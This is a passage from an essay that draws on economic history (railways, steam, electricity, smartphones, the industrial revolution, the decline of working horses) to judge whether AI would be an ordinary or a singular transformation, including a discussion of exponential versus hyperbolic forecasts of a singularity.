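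Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg (2019) then added manufacturing. In their model, many counties had fewer workers and machines than they could profitably use. When a railway arrived and factories expanded, revenue rose by more than costs did, and a calculation of freight costs misses this extra gain. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, reports their main finding that output in 1890 would have been 25 per cent lower without railways. That is at least five times Fogel's figure, and would take more than fourteen years of growth at 2 per cent to make up. It is probably a better estimate of the whole effect than Fogel's, but it depends on how badly the model's counties were using their resources to begin with. Spread over the sixty years since the first American lines, it comes to only about half a percentage point of growth a year.

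For steam and electricity, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of an economy among its sources. A new technology can contribute by giving workers more equipment, and by becoming cheaper or better to produce. Each effect counts in proportion to its weight in the economy:

contribution = (share of national income earned by the new equipment × growth of that equipment) + (share of output from the industry × growth of its productivity)

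British railways, for example, added about 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1850 and 1870. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 per cent a year, and railway profits were 2.1 per cent of national income. Multiplying these gives 0.12 points. Railway productivity rose by 3.5 per cent a year, and railway output was equal to 4 per cent of the economy, which gives another 0.14 points.

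Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, did this for steam engines in factories and mines as well, and added the two together. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam contributed at most 0.02 points a year from 1760 to 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year from 1850 to 1870, about eighty years after the patent. Until then, the engines were too costly for most uses. A unit of steam power in a Manchester textile mill cost as much in 1830 as in 1800, and water still supplied as much power as steam across Britain. Costs fell only when engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers, which used far less coal.

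In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) had already applied the method to electricity and computers in the United States. For electricity, he added a third term for gains to firms that used it, such as those from a better factory layout. The table compares some of his estimates.

| Technology | Place and years | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
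| Steam | Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity | United States, 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| Computers and communications | United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Crafts estimated that computers had already added more to yearly growth than steam ever did, and about as much as electricity had at a similar stage. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much more from computers so soon.

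Growth accounting has large gaps, however. It measures what investors in a technology earned, but doesn't subtract what the same money would have earned elsewhere. Without electricity, some of it would have gone into better steam engines, so the true loss would have been smaller than the figures in the table. The method can also understate a technology's contribution, because spillovers, the benefits to people who neither make nor own the equipment, are very hard to measure and can make up most of the total. Of the 0.98 points for electricity in the 1920s, about 0.7 come from the reorganisation of factories. Crafts assumed that electricity brought no such gain to offices, shops or farms, which is almost certainly too low. He included no spillovers for steam or computers. The statistics for computers also allow for improvements in quality in a way that those for steam and electricity don't,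 although he found that this explained only about 0.2 points of the difference.

Despite the gaps, the estimates are roughly similar in scale. In their best decades, the most famous technologies in history added between a third of a percentage point and two points to yearly growth. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, calls the effects of steam, electricity and computing big. They are big by the normal standards of economics, since one extra point of growth a year makes a country 28 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. But they are very small compared with the intelligence explosion Good imagined. Anyone who uses electricity to show that the world has already been through something like the singularity must therefore mean a change in how people lived, because the output figures show no change of that size.

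### Two per cent a year

Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, and Americans are now nearly twenty times richer than they were in 1870. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones plotted income per head from 1870 on a scale where steady growth makes a straight line, and found that the data fit one remarkably well. Income fell far below the line during the Great Depression and rose above it during the Second World War, but returned to it both times. A reader could not tell from the plot when electricity or the computer arrived.

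Even in the 1920s, Crafts's figures imply that income per head grew by only about 2.1 per cent a year, against 2.0 per cent over the whole period from 1899 to 1929. Productivity did surge, but mainly in manufacturing, which was less than a third of the economy. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing over the decade and by only 14 per cent on farms. Computers appear to have had a stronger effect for a while. Growth per head reached about 3.3 per cent a year in the late 1990s, partly because the economy was booming, but then slowed.

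The steady line may mean that great technologies don't change the growth trend, because each arrives slowly and affects some industries more than others, while dozens of lesser improvements go on elsewhere. Fogel drew this lesson from the railways, writing that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century". Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity would then predict that it will be important to many firms and change many jobs, while income per head keeps growing at about 2 per cent.

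The other reading is that growth would have slowed without each new technology. Every invention runs out of easy improvements. Factories can replace their shafts with motors only once, and after that electricity adds less each year. On this reading, growth stayed at 2 per cent because electricity, then the car, then the computer arrived in time to take over. Without electricity's contribution of 0.56 percentage points, and with nothing to replace it, income per head would have grown by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1899 and 1929, and Americans would have ended the period about 15 per cent poorer than they actually were.

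Economists who hold this view expect a slump when one technology fades before the next is ready. Their usual example is late Victorian Britain, between steam and electricity, which Crafts tested in his 2003 study. Growth in output per worker in British industry fell from 1.5 per cent a year in the middle of the century to 0.8 per cent after 1871. But steam's contribution to that growth rose over the same period, from 0.11 percentage points to 0.20, because factories were still installing engines quickly, so the fading of steam can't explain the slowdown.

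Computers fit the idea better. American output per hour grew by 2.7 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by about 1.5 per cent a year over the next two decades. Growth then rose to 2.8 per cent from 1995 to 2004, before falling to 1.3 per cent. Several economists trace both the rise after 1995 and the later fall to the making and use of computers and communications equipment. At least in this case, growth rose and fell with the technology's contribution, as the second reading predicts.

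Some evidence suggests that neither reading is complete. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, then by only 0.04 per cent a year until 1989. Income per head kept growing at close to its usual rate in those later years, partly because a larger share of the population, especially women, took paid jobs. Steady income growth can therefore hide large changes in its sources, some of which have nothing to do with inventions.

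The line cannot settle the question, because it would look the same under both readings. Choosing between them requires knowing how the country would have grown without electricity, and the same kind of unknown led Fogel and Hornbeck to disagree about railways. The second reading seems somewhat more plausible for recent decades, given what happened when the boost from computers faded. It also makes new technologies much more important, since they would be the reason growth continues at all.

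The steady trend is a good reason to doubt any forecast that a new technology will raise growth far above 2 per cent and keep it there, because none has done so in a century and a half. But if AI did, it would have an effect that neither electricity nor the computer had in the United States, so their example could not be used to dismiss it as ordinary.

### The smartphone and the missing trillions

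Apple released the first iPhone in 2007. Pew Research Center surveys found that 35 per cent of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011, 77 per cent by the end of 2016 and about 90 per cent in 2023. Electric light had reached only 3 per cent of homes after twenty years. Smartphones probably spread faster mainly because mobile networks and the internet already existed, and nobody had to rewire a house or rebuild a factory to use one.

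The same years were poor ones for productivity. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, worked out how much was at stake. Across the whole economy, growth in output per hour was 0.324 percentage points lower in each quarter after 2004 than it had been in the previous decade. That sounds trivial, but over the 43 quarters to the autumn of 2015 it compounds:

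1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15

If growth had continued at its earlier pace, output would have been about 15 per cent higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per person in the country. The slowdown began a few years before the iPhone, so smartphones can't have started it, but they plainly didn't end it.

Some economists suspected that the slowdown was partly an illusion. People spend hours a day on free maps, social networks and videos. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods at the price people pay, so it largely leaves out the benefit of free services. If a growing share of the improvements in people's lives came free through a phone, living standards could be rising as fast as ever while measured growth slowed. Syverson tested this explanation in four ways.

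He first noted that productivity had slowed in at least two dozen other rich countries at about the same time. If unmeasured digital goods explained the measured slowdown, it should have been largest in countries where people and firms used or made the most digital technology, but he found no such relation.

He then looked at existing estimates of how much the internet is worth to consumers beyond what they pay for it. Most were less than a tenth of the missing $2.7 trillion. The largest, which put a generous value on the time people spend online, was still only about a third of that amount.

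His third test concerned the companies that make digital goods and services. To fill the whole gap, their true sales growth since 2004 would need to be five times the recorded figure, and their output per hour would need to have risen by 363 per cent in eleven years.

The last test used the fact that a country's total income should equal its total output. If firms were paying people to make products that the firms then gave away, the wages would count towards income but the products would be missing from output. Measured income did exceed measured output after 2004, by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits, while workers' share of income had fallen.

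Syverson doesn't consider any of these tests decisive on its own. The first could miss errors that all countries share, and the second depends on how well economists can value things that have no price. Together, the tests make it very unlikely that free digital goods account for most of the slowdown, though these goods could still account for some of it.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers measured the value of digital services more directly in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They offered tens of thousands of Americans one choice each, to keep a digital service or to give it up for a set time in return for a sum that varied from person to person. The median value of a service is the sum that half of those offered it would accept. In 2017 the median value of a year's access was $17,530 for all search engines, $8,414 for email,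 $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, and people may name large sums when they don't expect to actually give something up. In a separate study of Facebook, the researchers therefore made some of the offers real. They paid a few randomly chosen participants only if they stayed off the site for a month. The median value of a month's access was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, which is still several hundred dollars a year for a free service.

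The figure for search engines alone is twice Syverson's $8,400, but this doesn't overturn his result, because he was asking how much extra value had appeared since 2004, and Americans already had search engines and email by then. GDP has never included the benefit that people get from a good beyond its price, whether the good is a search engine or clean water, so this hidden benefit could explain the slowdown only if it had grown much faster after 2004 than before. The sums also can't simply be added together, since a person who has lost online maps could still search for directions.

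In later work with the economists Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting Facebook's value to its users would add between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to measured growth. That is a large amount for one website, but yearly growth in output per hour had fallen by 1.5 points, so more than a dozen inventions as valuable as Facebook would be needed to make up the difference.

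The comparison with electricity is also a little unfair to the phone. Nobody ran such an experiment in 1929 to ask how much Americans would need to be paid to give up electric light, but the answer would surely have been far more than their electricity bills. Official output figures therefore understate the value of both inventions. But electricity also raised measured output, because a factory built around motors made more goods with the same labour and capital. The phone's clearest benefits, such as finding one's way in a strange town or talking to a relative abroad for free, mostly improve life outside work.

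Electricity had large effects that came slowly, while the smartphone spread quickly but had little visible effect on economic output. People who cite them together to show that the world adapts easily to great technologies are combining the depth of one with the speed of the other. Good and Vinge had in mind a change that was both deep and fast, and neither technology is an example of that.

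## How large a change must be to count as transformative

People call the smartphone, electricity and the industrial revolution "transformative", and in some sense each was. But their effects differ enormously in size, so anyone who compares them with the singularity has to say how large a change they mean.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort transformative changes into three levels. Even the lowest requires "practically irreversible change", meaning a lasting change that no group could undo, however determined and well funded, and that creates or destroys something with no real substitute. Removing electricity now, for example, would probably kill a great many people, because health care and trade depend on it. But small changes can also be hard to reverse. The QWERTY keyboard has survived since 1878 because replacing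 it would be too much trouble, though it has changed the world far less than electricity has. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider how many parts of life a change reaches (breadth) and how large it is for its time (extremity).

A *narrowly transformative* technology permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. A *transformative* technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, affects most important aspects of life and usually raises productivity across the economy. A *radically transformative* technology is also extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse a trend thought to be irreversible. In this classification, only the agricultural and industrial revolutions reach this level.

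The term "transformative AI" had an earlier and more demanding definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that it meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because this left much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which an AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

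- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and for about what people cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of all wages.
- It could itself drive the transition, for example as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

What Karnofsky calls transformative is thus what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative. Electricity meets their definition of "transformative" and falls short of his.

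### Six cases on the scale

The table applies Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's criteria to six cases.

| Change | Breadth | Extremity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | Mainly communication, leisure and finding one's way | Little visible effect on output | Narrowly transformative |
| Contraceptive pill | Family life, with effects on women's education and work | Large within that domain | Narrowly transformative, near the upper edge |
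| Electricity | Almost every part of life | Income kept growing at about its old rate | Transformative |
| Industrial revolution | Almost every part of life | Growth in income sped up for good | Radically transformative |
| Farming | Almost every part of life | Settled societies replaced bands of hunter-gatherers | Radically transformative |
| A machine able to do all human work | All paid work, and much else | Could end the economy's need for human labour | Radically transformative, or beyond |

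The smartphone ranks low, even though many people use one all day, because it mostly made existing activities more convenient. People could already make calls, take photographs, read maps and use the internet by other means. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the computer and the internet among general-purpose technologies. The smartphone is part of that group, which as a whole ranks one level higher than the phone alone.

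The pill is the hardest case. Nordmann named it as one of the few great inventions of his lifetime. It gave women a reliable way to avoid pregnancy that didn't depend on a man's cooperation, which made long training and a career easier to plan. A government could ban the pill, but it would find it far harder to reverse the changes in women's education and work since then. Those effects reach well beyond the family, which is the best reason for ranking the pill with electricity. But new laws and a growing demand for office workers also drew women into paid jobs, and birth rates in many industrial countries had begun to fall long before the pill. I would leave it on the lower level, without much confidence. The scale also seems to undervalue such inventions, because its main sign of a broad change is higher productivity, which a gain in personal freedom may not raise.

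Electricity clearly meets the test of breadth, but it fails on extremity because American income per head stayed close to its steady trend. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. They changed much more just after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the two world wars or the "second industrial revolution", to which electricity belongs. Even if growth would have faded without electricity, electricity would share the credit for the long rise in incomes with the other technologies in a series that began with steam.

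The industrial revolution qualifies as a series of that kind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a change of this size, so the steam engine by itself would rank lower. They add that AI may be an exception because it is a method that yields a cluster of technologies, such as language processing and machine vision. The industrial revolution also looked small for a long time. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports that British output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820. Someone who applied the scale in 1820 would probably have ranked it too low, and a judgement about AI in its first decade could be wrong in the same way.

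Farming spread mostly before written records, so no data on incomes or lifespans can show how extreme the change was. How transformative it counts as depends on the kind of change it made possible, since large permanent settlements, and the states that grew from them, needed farmers to supply their food.

The machine that can do all human work would easily satisfy the second part of Karnofsky's detailed definition, provided that it costs no more than the people it replaces. Most employers would not use it if it cost ten times as much. It could also meet the other test for the top level, the reversal of a trend. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) points out that wages and the number of jobs in industrial countries have risen fairly steadily since the middle of the nineteenth century. Many economists treat that rise as close to a law. But the scale has no level above the industrial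 revolution, so it puts Good's ultraintelligent machine in the same class as the plough, even though Karnofsky's definition allows for changes larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

### One word in two senses

A common version of the argument is that electricity and the smartphone transformed the world, the singularity would also transform it, and so the singularity would be nothing new. In the premise about electricity and the smartphone, "transformed" can mean only that daily life changed widely and permanently, while in the premise about the singularity it means a change at least as large as the industrial revolution. The conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both premises, so the argument equivocates.

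People who expect great things from AI run into the same ambiguity. Muehlhauser reports that most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it. He partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. The essay *The future will be weirder than that* criticises many animal-welfare campaigners for talking about "transformative AI" while picturing something like the steam engine or the internet. It argues that either AI progress slows down or the world becomes unrecognisable. That seems too quick, because AI could keep improving and still end up only about as important as electricity.

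One way to repair the argument is to strengthen the premise by using the industrial revolution as the precedent, as Shalizi does when he claims that the singularity already happened. He means a very large change throughout, so he doesn't equivocate, though his case may have other weaknesses. But the industrial revolution was one of the most disruptive events in history, so "nothing remarkable" is an odd conclusion to draw from it. Karnofsky starts from almost the same history and concludes the opposite. He argues that because there have been two such transitions in the last 10,000 years or so, one of them within the last 300, it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented or impossible.

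The other way to repair the argument is to weaken its conclusion and say that AI will be only about as important as electricity. This is also consistent, but the argument then claims that the singularity won't happen, rather than that it would be ordinary. The history of electricity can't establish that without evidence that AI will spread and work as electricity did. The view that the singularity is always happening also avoids the fault, because it depends on how smoothly change arrives and hardly at all on the size of any particular invention.

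Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "normal technology" can cause a similar confusion. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Narayanan in a 2026 interview what "normal" meant, Narayanan replied that it did not mean mundane, and that he expected AI to be transformative, "perhaps on the scale of electricity, the various industrial revolutions". His comparison covers two different levels of the scale. Mounk accepted that the change would take decades and that institutions would shape it, but objected that something as large as electricity "still feels, in some senses, pretty abnormal".

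Narayanan agreed that governments and businesses should take AI seriously. If AI were going to transform the economy in a year or two, he said, there would be no time to retrain anyone, and only something as drastic as a universal basic income would be enough. He thinks the change will take decades, which gives the usual policy tools time to work. So when he calls AI normal, he mostly means its pace and how people should respond to it. Mounk noticed this and suggested discussing speed and scale separately, adding that he wasn't yet sure whether he and Narayanan agreed about scale.

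Narayanan has a point about speed, because a society has far more chances to correct its mistakes in forty years than in two. But this doesn't answer Mounk's objection, because a change can be slow and still be the largest thing that happens to several generations. Narayanan himself mentions that social media had been affecting society on a massive scale for well over a decade before research and policy caught up. People had much longer to adapt to the industrial revolution, and it's the best test of whether time to adapt is enough.

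### What the cotton workers' experience proved

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared the growth of British output per worker with that of real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the early period after Engels, who described Manchester near the end of it. He argues that the new machines made capital more profitable, so owners' share of income grew from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested much of this income, and once there was enough capital to use the new methods fully, wages began to keep pace with output per worker.

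Crafts later checked these figures against better data and found a smaller gap between the growth of output and wages. He puts the rise in output per worker at about 39 per cent. The rise in wages is 18 per cent on Allen's own cost-of-living index, and rival estimates are as high as 35 and 46.5 per cent. On the highest estimate, from the economic historian Gregory Clark, wages grew more than output per worker. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher estimates, but he rejects the idea that employers took a growing share of income from labour. He puts labour's share at about 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860. In his view, the prices of British industrial goods such as cotton cloth fell much faster than the prices of what workers bought. Wages therefore kept up with the value of what workers produced, even though workers felt little richer.

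He also points out that the population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year. Before industry, growth that fast would have cut real wages by roughly a quarter by 1820. Even a small rise was therefore good by older standards, and it weakens any claim that the industrial revolution made workers poorer on average. The change could still have been remarkable to those who lived through it, although even an 18 per cent rise meant that wages grew by less than 0.3 per cent a year for two generations.

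Averages also hide the people who lost most. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the real wages of handloom weavers, who made cloth at home, more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Within a few decades, several hundred thousand skilled weavers had lost their trade to a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous factories.

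The weavers are especially relevant because an earlier change in the same industry had gone well. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Many people who had spun at home lost that work, but the cheap yarn had to be woven, and weaving was easy to learn and paid well for a while. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that many economists of the day concluded from this example that machinery would be just as painless everywhere.

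In 1817 the economist David Ricardo wrote in a letter that no new machine entirely replaces human labour, and in 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for it. By then power looms were already ruining the weavers. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had changed considerably, and he wrote privately that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' protests probably helped to change his mind, though no record shows exactly what did.

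The economists of Ricardo's time had a recent precedent from the same industry, often involving the same families, and it still led them to misjudge the power loom. Spinning machines had left plenty of work that only people could do, mostly weaving, and the power loom took that work away. The precedent applied only if displaced workers had other work to move into, and people who had seen one easy transition had little reason to notice that condition. Anyone who infers from electricity that AI will be easy to absorb needs to show that displaced workers will again have other work to move into.

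### Why the horses did not adapt

Horses illustrate the same mistake over a much longer period. The economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to theirs, and Tabarrok (2025) says in *What About The Horses?* that horses were among the most common replies to his claim that AGI would not make human labour worthless. The comparison is useful mainly because horses did so well for so long. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that a horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road. Some people therefore expected canals to put horses out of work, but cheaper transport led people to move far more goods. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But every station needed carts and cabs to take goods and passengers the last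 few miles, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

In 1901, a century and a half of evidence suggested that new machines created work for horses. England had 3.25 million working horses that year, the peak. By 1924, Clark writes, fewer than two million were left. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from more than 21 million in 1900 to three million in 1960. Canals and steam engines had each taken over part of a horse's work, but cars, lorries and tractors, after years of improvement, took over nearly all of it.

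Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to the machine. That is true, but horses had one too. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 tons of goods one mile (5 ton-miles), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor for 10 more ton-miles of haulage. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without it. As Clark puts it, there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed.

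The comparison has limits. In the discussion below the essay, readers asked why cheaper feed hadn't saved the horses, since the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. One likely reason is that stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time stayed expensive. An AI that could do most work might make nearly everything cheaper, including what people need to live, so a low wage might still support a person. People also want some services to come from other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention coaches, therapists, actors and athletes, whose customers are partly paying for human company or skill. Horses kept a few jobs of this kind too, such as racing and pony rides, but not enough to employ many of them.

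The case of horses disproves the general rule that workers who have survived every earlier machine will survive the next, but it doesn't show that people will share the horses' fate. The strongest reply on behalf of the dismissal is that British workers, unlike horses, could take up new kinds of jobs and change the laws they lived under, and they left their grandchildren far better off. Few people today would undo the industrial revolution. Allen puts the rise in wages after 1840 at 123 per cent, and improvements in health and income placed it at the top of the scale.

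That reply is correct about the long run, but many people did not live to see the long run. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, note that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to reflect the gains in productivity. A weaver who lost half his income in 1820 did not benefit from the higher wages of 1880. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute workers' eventual gains mainly to new kinds of work, which became widespread only after about 1850, and to a shift in power. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to support political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force. People adapted partly by treating the change as an emergency and fighting over who would benefit, so their example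 is a poor reason to think that a similar change needs no special concern.

A machine able to do all human work would also weaken both of those causes. It could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, and workers can't win much by striking if their employer doesn't need them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee answer that people, unlike horses, could still own shares in the machines, vote and, as a last resort, revolt. They concede that ownership is very unequal, with the poorer half of most societies holding only about 5 per cent of the wealth. They suggest Alaska as a model for sharing it more widely. Voters there approved a fund in 1976 that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. In 2014 the dividend was $1,884, far less than a year's wages.

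## Whether there can be a single point of break

The industrial revolution transformed Britain, but nobody can name the year it happened. Kelly, the *Wired* editor who challenged Kurzweil, thinks the singularity has no date either. He gave his reasons in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog The Technium. When he reposted it in 2026, he added a note calling the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion" that always seems about to happen and never comes.

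The essay makes two independent claims. Kelly argues that an exponential curve seems about to shoot upwards from every point on it, so a steep climb ahead is no sign that the present is special. He also argues that people living through a great transition cannot see it, and that only those who come afterwards can.

### Why an exponential curve always looks steep

Suppose that a country's output grows by 2 per cent a year, and so doubles every 35 years. Two centuries ago, output was about 2 per cent of its present level, and one century ago it was about 14 per cent. On a chart of those two centuries, the line stays near the bottom for most of its length, then climbs steeply at the right-hand edge. A two-century chart made 100 years earlier would have had the same shape, with smaller numbers up the side. The line looks steep at the end because the scale has to fit the latest and largest figure.

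Kelly later added pictures by Philip Winston that illustrate the same point. In the first, growth seems to turn vertical 30 years ahead. As Winston extends the curve ten years at a time, the part that looked vertical comes to look flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the edge.

Kelly also used "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book that plots major events in biological and technological evolution. The blogger Kevin Drum had noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) he complained that stopping there was cheating. He extended the chart's line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart.

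This absurd result comes from the chart's axes. The chart plots the time between one major event and the next against how long ago the event took place. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal steps along the bottom stand for 10,000 years ago, 1,000 years ago, 100 years ago and so on. The present never appears on such a scale, because there is always room for another step. If events a month ago came a week apart, the same line implies that events an hour ago came about 14 minutes apart. And because "ago" counts back from the day someone draws the chart, the same line drawn at any other date would give the same answer. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing it in 1800 and finding that the singularity was due at once. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but the point doesn't depend on him.)

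In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". A logarithmic scale that counts back from the present cannot continue into the future, so the chart shows only that change sped up in the past. Extending a trend requires an ordinary time scale and some reason to think that the technology behind it won't reach a limit first. Kurzweil is right about this, but it means that his "Countdown to Singularity" chart can't support his forecast, which has to rest on other evidence, such as the falling price and growing power of computers.

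His more important reply is that smooth growth can still have explosive effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million and changed the way much of the world communicated. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the effects of growth depend on the size reached, and steady growth can still cross a threshold at a particular moment.

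Kurzweil finished by agreeing with Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event". This concession considerably weakens the dismissal's second step, which says that earlier technologies never came as a single break. That fact counts against the singularity only if the singularity requires a break, and Kurzweil's version doesn't. He predicts smooth progress, so evidence that AI is progressing smoothly fits his prediction.

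The concession also creates a problem for Kurzweil. Electricity arrived gradually too, so he must show that the coming change will be larger or faster than earlier ones. His date of 2045 can only be the year when a rising line passes some level he considers high enough. After the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the singularity as a period, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, asked why anyone should then call it a singularity. His objection to the name is fair, but it doesn't show that the event won't happen.

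Good's intelligence explosion doesn't depend on this dispute, because he argued from what machine designers could do and never extended a curve.

### Growth that does point to a date

Kelly's claim about curves is true of exponential growth, but it fails for hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Compare two quantities that both start at 1:

exponential: *dx/dt = 0.02x*

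hyperbolic: *dx/dt = 0.02x²*, which gives *x(t) = 50 / (50 − t)*

Both start by growing at 2 per cent a year. After ten years they are still hard to tell apart, at 1.22 and 1.25, but after that they separate.

| Year | Exponential level | Hyperbolic level | Yearly growth rate on the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 8% |
| 43.75 | 2.4 | 8 | 16% |
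| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |

The hyperbolic curve doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and its formula reaches infinity in year 50. Dividing 1 by its growth rate gives the number of years left. The rate is 2 per cent in year 0, which leaves 50 years, and 4 per cent in year 25, which leaves 25, so observers in both years would calculate the same date. On the exponential curve, as Kelly says, the place where growth seems to turn vertical keeps moving ahead of the observer. One can therefore tell the two curves apart by checking whether the predicted date stays the same as time passes.

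Kelly and Kurzweil both treated the milestones in Kurzweil's book as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that one version of the list fits almost perfectly on a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2029. On that curve, great changes happened about once every thousand years around the time of Christ and about once a century around 1829. If Franklin had used the same curve in 1800, he would have found that such changes were more than a century apart and had no reason to expect a singularity in his lifetime.

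But Franklin would probably have chosen different events. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who dates printing in Europe to 1444, the rediscovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. Each gap is half the one before, so the historian concludes that history will converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people may give equal space in memory to longer and longer periods as they look further back, which would make recent events always seem to crowd together. His own list of milestones converges around 2040, and he warns readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to see it happen.

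If Schmidhuber is right about memory, Kelly's point holds for lists of milestones however growth actually proceeded. Korotayev later considered a similar effect in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* and concluded that the acceleration was mostly real. Theodore Modis, who compiled the list to which Korotayev fitted a curve, once raised the same doubt. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he answers that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, at least over the few centuries since the Renaissance.

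Modis's dates also provide a rough check on the curve. He dated the internet and the sequencing of the human genome to 1995, and he now dates the next milestone, AI, to 2023. The gap is 28 years, while Korotayev's formula implies about 17. Modis expects the next event of similar importance around 2050. Korotayev also thinks change is more likely to slow down after his date than to explode.

A hyperbolic formula must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat the infinity as an idealisation that signals a "change of regime". The new regime could be slower than the old one, and they note that the growth rate of world population had already peaked in 1970. A hyperbolic trend is therefore a reason to expect the present pattern to end, but it doesn't show what will replace it.

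Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains one obstacle to vertical growth. If AI systems improve their successors in cycles, growth can become vertical only if cycle lengths rapidly approach zero. Cycles of a fixed length cannot produce vertical growth, however large the improvements are. Any cycle that involves building or testing something takes some time, so real growth would have to stay below the vertical growth in the formula.

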